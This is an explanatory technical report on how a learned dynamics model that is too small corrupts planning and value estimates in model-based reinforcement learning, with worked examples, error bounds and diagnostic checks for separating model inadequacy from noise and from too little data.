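# When a learned dynamics model is too small: how limited model capacity corrupts planning and value estimates in reinforcement learning

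## What a learned dynamics model is for, and three ways it can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state of its environment from the current state and an action. The agent can then practise on simulated experience and needs less real experience, which helps when real experience is slow or expensive to collect, as with robots. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) counts the game-playing system MuZero among the successes of this approach, but also describes such methods as brittle and highly sensitive to errors in the model.

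More data will often fix a poor model, but not one that is too small to represent the environment at any setting of its parameters. An agent that relies on such a model can learn more slowly than an agent with no model, or fail to learn the task.

### Action values and how an agent learns them

At time step $t$, the environment is in state $s_t$. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_{t+1}$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. For an agent on a grid, the state might be its two coordinates and the actions up, down, left and right. In a Markov decision process, the usual formal setting, the probabilities of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

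A policy is a rule for choosing actions. To compare policies, the agent adds up future rewards, using a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 to give later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. The action value $q(s,a)$ is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following its policy from then on. An agent that knew the action values of the best possible policy would not need to plan, because it could take the action with the highest value in every state. The greedy policy does this with the agent's current estimates of the action values.

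Q-learning estimates these values from single transitions. After each one, the agent computes a value target,

$$U_1 = r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a \hat q(s_{t+1}, a),$$

and moves its estimate $\hat q(s_t,a_t)$ a small way towards it. The first part of the target is a reward that the agent really received. The second part is the agent's own current estimate for the state it reached, and the practice of ending a target with such an estimate is bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn at every step without waiting to see how things turn out, at the price of building new estimates on old ones that may be wrong.

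A deep Q-network (DQN) applies this rule with a neural network in place of a table of values. Two techniques keep training stable. The agent stores its transitions in a replay buffer and learns from random batches of them, so that consecutive updates do not all come from the same stretch of experience and each transition is used many times. It also computes its targets with a second copy of the network, which it refreshes only at intervals, so that the targets stay fixed between refreshes. DQN uses no learned dynamics model and is the model-free baseline for most of the experiments relevant here.

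### What a model can output

The replay buffer behaves somewhat like a model, because looking up a stored state and action returns what happened. Zaheer (2020), in *Selective Dyna-style Planning Using Neural Network Models with Limited Capacity*, a master's thesis from the University of Alberta, points out that a buffer can only replay stored transitions, whereas a learned function that generalises well can predict the results of actions that the agent has never tried, in states that it has never visited. These extra predictions are the reason to learn a model, but no stored transition supports them.

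A distribution model gives the probability of every possible next state and reward, a sample model draws one possible outcome at random, and an expectation model gives the average outcome. *Planning with Expectation Models* (Wan, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) compares their drawbacks. A full distribution is large. For a state described by $m$ numbers, the mean takes $m$ numbers, the second moment $m \times m$, and the third $m \times m \times m$. A sample model's output is small, but the agent has to draw many samples to get a representative set of outcomes. An expectation model is compact, deterministic and the easiest to learn, but it discards information. If an action always switches on exactly one of two lights, each half the time, the average outcome is "half on, half on", which is also the average if each light switches on independently half the time.

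Whether this loss matters depends on the value function. Wan and colleagues prove that an expectation model loses nothing when values are linear in the numbers that describe the state, because the value of the average outcome then equals the average of the values. This equality generally fails when a neural network estimates the values. For example, if an agent passes a pillar on the left or right with equal chance, its average position is inside the pillar, where the value estimate is meaningless. In a deterministic environment, the average outcome is the only outcome, so a model that fits the dynamics does not have this problem. Zaheer uses expectation models and simulates only from states and actions with deterministic results, so that randomness does not confound the test of model capacity.

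### Two ways to learn from simulated experience

Dyna is the oldest and simplest scheme. After each real step, the agent updates its values and its model, then uses its remaining computing time for simulated steps. In Dyna-Q, the version built on Q-learning, the agent picks a state it has seen before and an action it took there, uses the model to predict the reward and next state, and applies the Q-learning update to the result. According to *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020), Dyna's defining feature is that its updates do not distinguish real from simulated experience.

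An early experiment shows how much real experience this can save. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton ran a Dyna agent in a 6 by 9 maze with a single reward at the goal, and varied the number of simulated steps per real step between 0, 10 and 100. With 100, the agent had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without simulation, each early trip taught the agent only one more step of the route, counting back from the goal. With simulation, it already had a policy for much of the maze halfway through its second trip. A maze this small fits in a table, so the model had room for every transition, and the result shows how much simulation helps when capacity is not a limit. If the model is wrong somewhere, the agent updates its values from the wrong predictions just as it would from real experience.

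Model-based value expansion, or MVE, uses the model more sparingly. Feinberg, Wan and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it as a way to improve the targets of a model-free learner. The agent takes a real transition from its replay buffer and lets the model carry on from there for a few steps under the current policy, which for a DQN-style agent is the greedy one. A simulated run of this kind is a rollout. With hats for estimated and simulated quantities, the $h$-step target is

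$$U_h = r_{t+1} + \big(\gamma \hat r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 \hat r_{t+3} + \dots + \gamma^{h-1} \hat r_{t+h}\big) + \gamma^h \max_a \hat q(\hat s_{t+h}, a).$$

The bracket holds the simulated rewards. For $h=1$ it is empty, the last state is the real $s_{t+1}$, and the formula reduces to the Q-learning target. Each rollout yields a target for every length up to its end, and the agent moves its estimate towards a weighted average of them:

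$$U_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H+1} w_h U_h, \qquad \sum_{h=1}^{H+1} w_h = 1.$$

Here $H$ is the number of simulated steps. Zaheer weights all the targets equally. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (Buckman, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) describes MVE as using only the longest target.

Suppose every move gives a reward of −1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and two simulated steps follow the real one. The agent's best value estimate is −5 at the real next state, −3 at the first simulated state and −2 at the second. The targets that bootstrap from these three states are −5.5, −4.33 and −4.17, with an average of −4.67. The longer targets immediately use the better estimates further along the path, which the estimate at the next state does not yet reflect. They also depend less on bootstrapping, since the final estimate has a weight of $\gamma^h$, which is 0.73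 for the longest target and 0.9 for the shortest. But if the second simulated state lies behind a wall that the model cannot represent, the improvement is not real. Feinberg and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error in terms of the model's error.

The agent uses the model rather than longer stretches of real experience because the model can simulate what would happen under the agent's current policy. Stored trajectories follow the policy the agent had when it collected them, including exploratory moves.

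Zaheer's thesis gives two versions of where a rollout begins. A diagram in the background chapter shows the model simulating a trajectory from the first step. The pseudocode in Appendix B starts the model at the real next state of a stored transition, simulates $H$ steps and averages $H+1$ targets. This report uses the second version because it agrees with Buckman and colleagues and with Talvitie and colleagues, and because it keeps the one-step target free of model error, so an agent that puts all its weight on that target is doing ordinary Q-learning. Below, $h$ counts every transition in a target, including the real first one, and $H$ counts only the simulated ones. $H=4$ in Zaheer's experiments is therefore the same depth as $h=5$ in those of Talvitie and colleagues.

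### Slippery floors, unmet obstacles and separate coordinates

Zaheer uses the example of an agent learning to navigate to sort the causes of model error. The agent can move in four directions, and it stays where it is if it tries to move into an obstacle.

Suppose first that some floors are slippery, so a step to the right sometimes moves the agent left. Even a perfect model cannot predict which will happen next time. This unpredictability comes from the environment and is called aleatoric uncertainty.

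Now suppose there is no ice and the agent has moved around without yet hitting an obstacle. Many settings of the model's parameters fit its data equally well but disagree about what happens at an obstacle, so the model's prediction there is arbitrary. Uncertainty about which parameters are right is parameter uncertainty, which Talvitie and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty.

In the last case, the agent has bumped into every obstacle many times, but its model predicts the next horizontal position from only the current horizontal position and the action, and does the same for the vertical. Whether an obstacle blocks the way depends on both coordinates, so this model cannot represent obstacles. It treats the whole floor as open, which makes most of its predictions right. Zaheer calls the resulting doubt structural uncertainty. The error itself is more commonly called model inadequacy, the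 term used from here on. It can come from an assumption built into the model, such as treating the coordinates separately, or from a lack of capacity, such as a neural network with too few hidden units (its internal computing elements) for the function it has to learn. Abbas and colleagues consider model inadequacy typical, since real dynamics can be very complex and nobody knows their form in advance. In their experiments, models that were too small badly damaged learning.

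### Splitting the squared error

A standard result in statistics puts these causes into one equation. Write $x$ for a state and action, $y$ for the outcome (one coordinate of the next state, say), and $f_D$ for the model that results from training on a dataset $D$. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, split the expected squared error at $x$ as follows:

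$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_D(x)-y)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mathbb{E}[y|x])^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f_D(x)-\mathbb{E}_D[f_D(x)])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_D[f_D(x)]-\mathbb{E}[y|x]\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}$$

The expectation over $D$ is an average over all the datasets the agent might have collected. The derivation adds and subtracts the two averages inside the square. The cross terms vanish because the noise in a new outcome is independent of the training data and deviations from an average have mean zero.

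Aleatoric uncertainty causes the irreducible error. If a step to the right from position 2 leads to position 3 with probability 0.9 and slips back to position 1 otherwise, the single prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 2.8, and that error is still 0.36.

Model inadequacy appears as squared bias. Suppose a dry floor has ten rows, with an obstacle at position 3 in only one of them, and the agent visits the rows equally often. From position 2, a step to the right takes the agent to 3 in the nine open rows and leaves it at 2 in the row with the obstacle. A model that receives only the horizontal coordinate must make the same prediction for all ten rows, and the prediction with the least squared error is 2.9. The squared bias is 0.01 in each open row and 0.81 in the row with the obstacle. The average over all ten rows is only 0.09, so someone who checks only the average could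 miss that the model wrongly predicts the agent will move into the obstacle.

Parameter uncertainty mostly shows up as variance, but limited data can also cause bias. Suppose the model receives both coordinates and has ample capacity, and half of the datasets the agent might have collected include a collision at that obstacle. Models trained on those datasets correctly predict 2, while the others extrapolate from the open floor and predict 3. The average prediction is 2.5, so the variance and the squared bias are both 0.25. Model inadequacy differs in that its bias remains even with unlimited data.

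Nothing removes aleatoric uncertainty, although a distribution or sample model can describe it. More data reduces parameter uncertainty if it comes from the relevant states. Another thousand steps across open floor provide no information about obstacles. Fixing model inadequacy requires more capacity, or a different structure if the structure is at fault. The coordinate-by-coordinate model would still predict 2.9 after a million collisions if the agent kept visiting the rows in the same proportions.

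In the classical account, a richer class of functions has less bias but more variance, so a larger model needs more data to be reliable. Neal (2019) found no such trade-off when widening neural networks, contrary to the conclusions of Geman and colleagues, and argued that textbooks should stop presenting it as universal. The risk of overfitting is therefore a weaker reason to keep a dynamics model small than it once seemed. Limits on memory and computing time are a better reason, and Talvitie and colleagues accept that a more expressive model may not always be practical.

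## How an error in the model becomes an error in the value estimate

An agent chooses actions by their estimated values, so a wrong prediction of the next state does harm only if it changes one of those estimates. In a single MVE update, a wrong prediction can change the estimate at several points.

### One update, step by step

The rollout starts at the real next state $s_{t+1}$, and the model predicts each later state from the one before it. If the first simulated state is slightly off, the next prediction starts from the wrong state and adds an error of its own. Feinberg and colleagues found in tests on "cheetah", a simulated running robot, that the distance between predicted and real states grew with the number of simulated steps.

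Feinberg and colleagues and Abbas and colleagues both gave their agents the true reward function, so the model only had to learn the dynamics. But if the model predicts the wrong state, even the true reward function returns the wrong reward.

The agent also chooses its simulated actions at these wrongly predicted states, where the greedy action may differ from the one it would take in the true state. When it does, the rest of the rollout follows a course that the current policy would not produce in the real environment.

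Finally, the target bootstraps from the value estimate at the last simulated state. That state may be wrong, and the value estimate there may also be poor, for example because the agent has never been near that state.

In a deterministic environment these errors add up exactly. Write $v$ for the true value of a state under the current policy, $\hat v$ for the agent's estimate of it, and $s_{t+h}$ for the state the agent would really reach after $h$ steps. The error of the $h$-step target is

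$$U_h - q(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{k=2}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}\big(\hat r_{t+k}-r_{t+k}\big) + \gamma^h\big(\hat v(\hat s_{t+h})-v(\hat s_{t+h})\big) + \gamma^h\big(v(\hat s_{t+h})-v(s_{t+h})\big).$$

The sum contains the reward errors, including those caused by wrong actions. The middle term is the error of the value estimate, and the last is the error from evaluating that estimate at the wrong state. For $h=1$, only the middle term remains, because the agent actually reached $s_{t+1}$.

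The parts of the error can cancel by chance, but they do not average out over time as random noise does. Noise in a real reward differs from one transition to the next, so small update steps average it out. An inadequate model makes much the same error every time the agent replays a transition, so the estimate moves steadily towards the wrong value.

The agent then uses the state's value estimate to update the values of all states that lead to it, so an error in the estimate spreads to them. DQN's target network, a second copy of the value network, only delays this until the next refresh. In Dyna, the value of an impossible simulated state can also affect the values of real states. The agent uses the estimate to choose its next actions too, so the error affects what data it collects.

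### A wall that the model cannot represent

In a hypothetical example, an agent stands at a wall. Its only reward is 1 for reaching a goal on the other side, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Going round the wall takes 20 steps, so it is worth $0.99^{19}$, or 0.826. Pushing against the wall leaves the agent where it is. But the model cannot represent walls, so it predicts that a push takes the agent through the wall and leaves it eight steps from the goal. That would make pushing worth $0.99^8$, or 0.923.

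Assume the agent already has correct values for going round and for all states on the far side. It now uses four equally weighted targets to update its estimate for pushing. One is the real one-step target, and the other three use the model even for the first action, as in Abbas and colleagues' diagram of MVE.

The real target is $0.99 \times 0.826 = 0.818$, because the agent pushed, received no reward and is still at the wall, where its best option is to go round. This is the correct value of pushing once and then going round. The three simulated targets are all 0.923. The average of the four targets is about 0.897, which is higher than the 0.826 for going round, so pushing becomes the greedy action.

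Now the real target goes wrong as well. It bootstraps from the best estimate at the wall, and the best estimate is now the one for pushing. The estimate $q$ comes to rest where it equals its own average target:

$$q = \tfrac14\,(0.99\,q + 3 \times 0.923), \qquad q \approx 0.920.$$

A greedy agent with this estimate pushes against the wall forever, and its true return is 0. More data does not help as long as the model keeps predicting a way through. Each failed push adds a correct record to the replay buffer, but that record affects only the one-step target, which contributes little more than a discounted copy of the estimate it should correct.

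Giving the simulated targets less weight may not correct the choice of action, because about 8% of the total weight is enough to make pushing the greedy action. The correct values of the two actions differ by only 0.008, since a push wastes a single step, whereas the model overstates the value of pushing by 0.105.

When the model takes over only at the real next state, MVE avoids the error only if the agent's estimates already rank the two actions correctly. After a real push the agent is still at the wall, and the rollout starts there with the greedy action. If that action is to go round, the model simulates it correctly and every target for pushing is 0.818. But the agent may at some point estimate a higher value for pushing, perhaps early on, before it has learned the way round. The rollout then pushes through the wall, the three simulated targets become $0.99^9$, or 0.914, and the estimate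 for pushing settles near 0.910.

The model's error also distorts value estimates in states where the model is accurate. Suppose the agent has taken $k$ steps of the way round and can go back the way it came. Going on is worth $0.99^{19-k}$. Going back to push appears to be worth about $0.99^k \times 0.920$, which is higher for every $k$ up to 5. An exploring agent therefore has to get six steps along the route before its value estimates favour continuing.

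In practice the model would keep changing, because it trains on what the agent does. On the ten-row floor of the previous section, the model's prediction of 2.9 depends on equal visits to all ten rows. If the agent gets stuck at the one obstacle until half of its stored steps from position 2 are collisions, the least-squares prediction moves to 2.5. The squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.25 at the obstacle and rises from 0.01 to 0.25 in each of the nine open rows. No setting of the model is right in both places, so new data can only shift error between them. An agent might get free of the obstacle and then go wrong somewhere else.

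### A bound on the error

How much model error can MVE tolerate before it does worse than the value estimate it started from? Feinberg and colleagues give a partial answer. They call the value estimate the critic and write $\hat V_H$ for the value of a state after $H$ simulated steps and a bootstrapped end, so the longest MVE target is the real reward plus $\gamma \hat V_H(s_{t+1})$. Their theorem bounds its mean squared error (MSE):

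$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{real}}(\hat V_H) \;\le\; c_1^2\epsilon^2 + (1+c_2\epsilon)\,\gamma^{2H}\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{imagined}}(\hat V).$$

The left side is an average over the real states where rollouts start, while the critic's error on the right is an average over the simulated states where they end. The number $\epsilon^2$ bounds the mean squared distance between simulated and real states at every step of the rollout. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ grow at most linearly with how steeply rewards and values change from one state to the next, and they do not depend on $H$ when $\gamma<1$.

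The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, a deterministic policy and a known reward function. To keep the formula short, it also assumes that the critic's MSE on imagined states is at least $\epsilon^2$. The most important assumption here is that rewards and true values are Lipschitz, meaning that they change only gradually with the state. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall can be almost touching and still differ in value by 0.1, which makes the constants enormous. The bound is therefore weakest in the kind of place where a small model is likely to fail.

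The first term on the right comes from the model's error, and the second comes from the critic's error, which discounting reduces. We neglect $c_2\epsilon$ and assume that the critic is equally accurate on real and imagined states. With $\gamma = 0.95$, $H=4$ and $c_1^2\epsilon^2 = 0.1$, $\gamma^{2H}$ is 0.663, so the bound is lower than the critic's own error only when that error exceeds $0.1/(1-0.663)$, or about 0.30.

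| Critic's own MSE | Bound on the MSE after expansion |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 |

At the start of training the critic is poor, and even a mediocre model can improve on it. As the critic improves, the error contributed by the model does not shrink with it. More data would lower $\epsilon$, and the break-even point with it, if the model had enough capacity. When the model is too small, $\epsilon$ has a floor, so the same rollouts that helped early in training may do harm later. The bound makes this reversal plausible but does not prove it, because an upper bound limits how large the error can be without giving its actual size.

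The figure of 0.30 is also optimistic because it assumes that the model's error and the critic's error are unrelated. The proof in the appendix ends with a constant where the theorem has $c_2\epsilon$, and that constant does not vanish as the model improves. It arises because the two errors can reinforce each other. In the worst case, their root-mean-square sizes add. If the model's part is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.316, the expanded estimate is then guaranteed to be more accurate than the critic only if the critic's root-mean-square error exceeds $0.316/(1-0.95^4)$, or 1.70. That is an MSE of 2.9, almost ten times the break-even point for unrelated errors.

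This argument depends on the discount factor. Abbas and colleagues ran Acrobot, their main test of small models, with $\gamma = 1$. The factor $\gamma^{2H}$ is then 1, so the bound can never fall below the critic's error if the critic is equally accurate everywhere. MVE with large models still sped up learning on Acrobot, so the benefit probably came from the critic being more accurate at the simulated states than at the real ones. This is plausible in a task with a goal, where accurate values spread backwards from the goal and a rollout moves the agent towards it.

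### When a perfect model still disappoints

The critic can also be less accurate on simulated states than on stored ones, and Feinberg and colleagues argue that it usually is. A rollout under the current policy can soon reach states that the older, exploratory data in the buffer doesn't cover. If the critic trains only on stored states, its errors where the rollouts end can be large enough to cancel the benefit of the discount.

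One experiment removed model error altogether by replacing the cheetah agent's learned model with the physics simulator itself. The base learner was DDPG, a model-free relative of DQN for continuous actions, and each setting was run six times. Short rollouts helped, but beyond a certain length, longer ones made performance worse, even though every simulated state was correct.

Their remedy, the TD-$k$ trick, trains the critic on the simulated states as well as on the real one. For the state reached after $t$ of $H$ simulated steps, the remaining $H-t$ steps of the rollout supply the target. With this trick and the perfect simulator, longer rollouts kept helping, with diminishing returns.

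The trick also improved results with learned models, but it does not correct the model. In the wall example, the critic is already accurate on the far side, and further training there leaves the estimate for pushing just as wrong. If the model predicts states that cannot occur, training on them uses some of the critic's capacity. Feinberg and colleagues used a model with eight layers of 128 units and simulated ten steps for a cheetah and a swimming robot. They found the same kind of model "inadequate" for a walking robot, so they cut rollouts to three steps there, and the improvement over DDPG was smaller. They did not establish whether capacity or data was the cause.

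In *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion*, Palenicek, Lutter and Peters (2022) noted that Dyna-style algorithms with plain one-step targets were outperforming value expansion, and wrote that the theoretical justification for value expansion "does not seem to hold" in practice. The usual explanation is that model errors compound over the rollout, but the cheetah result gives a reason to doubt that this is the only cause. An agent that does badly with MVE may have a poor model, a critic that was not trained on simulated states, or both. The direct way to find out is to run the agent with the true dynamics, where a simulator allows it.

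### What remains with unlimited data

Bounds on value error do not specify how much reward the agent loses. The usual measure of that loss is regret, the difference between the return of the best possible policy and that of the learned policy. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault et al., 2025) bounds regret for an agent that learns from a fixed dataset and gets no further experience before deployment. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the parameters of its dynamics model and looks for the policy with the best average return under that distribution.

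They measure misspecification, their word for model inadequacy, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the information lost when the model's distribution over outcomes replaces the true one. $\epsilon_{\text{miss}}$ is the smallest average divergence that any setting of the parameters can achieve. The average gives more weight to states that the agent reaches early, since an error there affects everything after it. As the dataset grows without limit, the bound on expected regret becomes

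$$2R_{\max}\sqrt{1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{C\,\epsilon_{\text{miss}}}{1-\gamma}\Big)} + \epsilon_{\text{Bayes}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible regret, $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $\epsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the loss from imperfect optimisation of the policy. (This form comes from the proof, because the statement of the theorem mistakenly swaps the root and the exponential.) A finite dataset adds a term inside the exponential that is inversely proportional to the number of transitions, but the misspecification term does not shrink with more data.

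The formula is of little use for predicting actual losses. Regret cannot exceed $R_{\max}$, so the bound rules nothing out once the root passes one half. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $C=1$, the value Fellows and colleagues use for a plot, this happens when $\epsilon_{\text{miss}}$ reaches about 0.003. A model with Gaussian noise of the right size reaches that level when its typical bias is 8% of the noise's standard deviation. Fellows and colleagues point out that bounds of this form depend on constants that nobody can determine in practice.

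Relative to $R_{\max}$, the misspecification term grows with the discount factor $\gamma$, roughly as $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ while the term is small. The corresponding term for MOReL, an earlier offline method, grows as $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, these factors are 10 and 99. They are not directly comparable because the two bounds measure misspecification differently, but in both bounds the same misspecification allows more regret when the agent looks further ahead.

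This agent also relies on its model far more than an MVE agent does, because it trains its policy entirely in simulation. Every MVE target includes a real reward, and when the model starts at the real next state, one target has no direct model error. The regret bound does not carry over to MVE.

### Wrong values that still rank the actions correctly

A greedy agent chooses the best action as long as that action has the highest estimated value, even if the estimates are far off. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) works out when this happens. The paper studies misspecified models of rewards and values, not of dynamics, but the question of how an error affects the choice of action is the same.

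The simplest case is a bandit, a problem with a single state in which the agent repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown average rewards. Here the two actions have average rewards of 20 and 3. The agent's model has one parameter $\theta$ and predicts $3\theta$ for the first action and $\theta$ for the second, so it cannot fit both rewards. If the rewards have no noise, the least-squares estimate of $\theta$ always lies between 3 and 6.7, whatever mixture of actions the agent has tried. Since $3\theta$ is greater than $\theta$ throughout that range, the agent always picks the first action, which is the better one.

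The same holds if the actions give rewards of 20 and 18. Even the best fit now misses at least one reward by 8.5, more than four times the difference between the two rewards. After equal numbers of trials the model predicts 23.4 and 7.8, which is far too low for the second action, but the agent still chooses correctly. If the rewards are instead 18 and 20, $\theta$ is still positive, so the agent keeps choosing the first action and gets 2 less than it could each time. It is hard to tell from the size of the error which of these cases an agent is in.

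Banerjee and Gopalan call a problem robust if the fitted model ranks the best action first whatever mixture of data it is fitted to. They prove that, for problems inside the robust region and not on its edge, two standard algorithms have total regret that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, however large the misspecification. This is compatible with earlier worst-case results, in which regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, because a worst case can be a problem that is not robust.

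They extend the idea to problems with several steps and to fitted Q-learning, which estimates action values by regression from the last step back to the first. Suppose the estimates for the next step rank the best action first in every state. The condition is that the regression for the current step must then do so too, whatever the exact numbers, and that this must hold at every step. It must also survive small changes of up to $\delta$ in the frequencies of the transitions in the data. The greedy policy is then optimal with probability above $1-\varepsilon$ after

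$$T \ge \frac{1}{2\delta^2}\ln\frac{S^2AH}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes, where $S$, $A$ and $H$ are the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 3,300 episodes. Narrowing the margin $\delta$ to 0.01 raises it to about 83,000.

The wall example fails such a test because the model's error reverses the order of two actions whose correct values are almost equal. If we add a second goal with the same reward seven steps away on the near side of the wall, the best action at the wall is worth $0.99^6$, or 0.941, which is more than the average target of 0.925 for pushing. The agent then never acts on the error, even though the model is as wrong about the wall as before. An agent cannot check in advance whether it meets the condition, because the condition depends on the best action in every state, which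 the agent is still trying to learn.

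## Telling a model that is too small from noise and from too little data

A few checks can show where a model's errors come from, and the remedy depends on the source, though nobody can know in advance whether the errors will mislead the agent.

The checks need a fixed set of transitions. An agent that is still learning keeps changing its data, so a rise in error may only mean that it has reached a harder part of the environment. The test data should be whole episodes kept out of training, because neighbouring transitions within an episode are nearly identical.

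### Four checks on a fixed set of transitions

The first test is to train the model on growing amounts of data and compare its error on the training data with its error on the held-out episodes. In linear regression, if a model with $k$ weights can represent the true function and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2(1-k/n)$ on the $n$ training samples and $\sigma^2(1+k/n)$ on new outcomes at the same inputs. With 50 weights and 100 samples, the training error is half the noise variance and the error on new outcomes is 1.5 times it. With 5,000 samples, both are within 1% of the noise variance. Neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, but a wide gap between the two errors still points to too little data. If the gap has closed and the error is still high, more data of the same kind will not help.

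The next test is to train a larger model on the same data. If the held-out error falls, the original model was too small. The larger model can be far too slow for the agent to use, since it only has to run once, offline. But it must remove the restriction that causes the error. Extra hidden units for each coordinate would not help the coordinate-by-coordinate model, because it would still treat the coordinates separately.

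Noise can be measured without a model by repeating the same action in the same state, because half the average squared difference between two outcomes estimates the noise variance. On the slippery floor, where one step in ten goes the wrong way, two attempts end two positions apart 18% of the time and otherwise agree. Half the average squared difference is therefore 0.36, which accounts for the best model's entire error. On the dry floor repeats always agree, so none of the coordinate-by-coordinate model's error of 0.09 is noise. A robot rarely returns to exactly the same state, so its noise has to be estimated from pairs of nearby states. This tends to overestimate the noise, because part of the difference in outcomes comes from the distance between the states.

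The last check is to train several models from different random initial weights. For $K$ models with predictions $f_k$ and average prediction $\bar f$, the average squared error splits exactly:

$$\frac1K\sum_k (f_k-y)^2 = (\bar f-y)^2 + \frac1K\sum_k (f_k-\bar f)^2.$$

The last term is the disagreement between the models, which can be computed without knowing the true outcome $y$. Suppose five models predict 2.88, 2.89, 2.90, 2.91 and 2.92 at the obstacle, where the agent stays at 2. Their disagreement is 0.0002, but the squared error of their average is 0.81. When models agree this closely on a wrong answer in a state with plenty of data and no noise, they share a limitation.

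### Poor training and missing information

That limitation may come from training rather than from the number of hidden units. Zaheer counts the training procedure as part of what defines the functions a network can learn, so a network that could represent the dynamics but never finds the right weights also has limited capacity. The remedy in that case is better training, which may take fewer resources than a larger network. An improvement from enlarging the model doesn't show which problem it had, because larger networks can also be easier to train.

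Longer training, several learning rates, and plain squared error are worth trying before blaming the model's size. A sharper test is to train the model on the outputs of a second network of the same size with random weights. The model can fit these targets exactly, so any error that remains on plentiful data is a failure of training. A good fit is weaker evidence that training is not the problem, because the real dynamics may be harder to learn than a random network's function.

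Missing state information is easy to mistake for noise. If the agent on the ten-row floor senses only its horizontal position, a step right from 2 leads to 3 nine times out of ten and otherwise leaves it at 2. The outcomes have a variance of 0.09, which equals the average error of the inadequate model that ignored the vertical coordinate. One can test for missing information by adding earlier states and actions to the model's input. For instance, if the state records a position but no velocity, one earlier position supplies most of what is missing, and the error should drop. With a simulator, one can also restore the complete internal state and repeat the same action. If outcomes differ for the same recorded state but agree for the same internal state, the recorded state is missing information.

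| Cause of error | More data | Larger model | Repeats of the same recorded state and action | Separately trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Error levels off | No gain | Differ | Agree on the average outcome |
| Too little data | Held-out error falls | No reliable gain | Agree | Disagree away from the data |
| Model too small | Error levels off | Error falls | Agree | Often agree on a wrong answer |
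| Poor training | Error stays high | Error may fall | Agree | May agree or disagree |
| Missing state information | Error levels off | No gain | Differ | Agree on the average outcome |

A model's errors can have several causes at once, and the causes can differ between regions of the environment, so the checks are more useful when applied to each region separately.

### Why more data removes the doubt but not the error

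The agreement between inadequate models has a theoretical explanation. In Bayesian inference, a prior distribution gives each setting of the parameters an initial probability, and the data turns it into a posterior distribution. The spread of the posterior is the parameter uncertainty. For two settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

$$\log\frac{p(\theta_1|D)}{p(\theta_2|D)} = \log\frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(y_i|x_i,\theta_1)}{p(y_i|x_i,\theta_2)}.$$

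On average, each term of the sum equals the second model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth minus the first model's. The sum therefore grows in proportion to $n$ in favour of whichever model is closer to the truth, even if both are wrong. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that the posterior concentrates near the closest available model, under conditions on the prior and the complexity of the model class.

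Suppose a model of the dry floor makes the same prediction for a step right from position 2 in all ten rows and assumes Gaussian errors with standard deviation 0.3. With a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of that prediction after $n$ of these transitions is $0.3/\sqrt n$. After 10,000 transitions, it is 0.003, and the prediction is close to 2.9. At the obstacle, the prediction is wrong by 0.9, which is 300 times the posterior standard deviation.

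The theorem assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution, but an agent's data changes with its policy. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) extends a classical result about the shape of the posterior to misspecified models without the usual smoothness conditions, but it requires the log-likelihood to be concave in the parameters, which is generally not true for neural networks. So it is reasonable to expect disagreement between networks to vanish, but this should be tested by experiment, and disagreement that comes from training itself may persist.

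### Ensembles, dropout and prior functions

Exact Bayesian inference is intractable for large networks, so practitioners use substitutes. The simplest is an ensemble of networks trained from different random initial weights. The variance of their predictions, called ensemble variance, should be small where the networks have seen plenty of data and large elsewhere.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. It runs the same input through the network several times, switching off hidden units at random each time, and computes the variance of the predictions.

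Randomised prior functions add the output of a fixed random network to that of each trainable network in an ensemble. Training makes each trainable network compensate for its fixed one where there is data, but elsewhere the members' predictions still differ because their fixed networks differ. For linear models with Gaussian noise, the method is equivalent to exact Bayesian inference. Bootstrapping makes the members differ more by training each on its own resample of the data, drawn with replacement.

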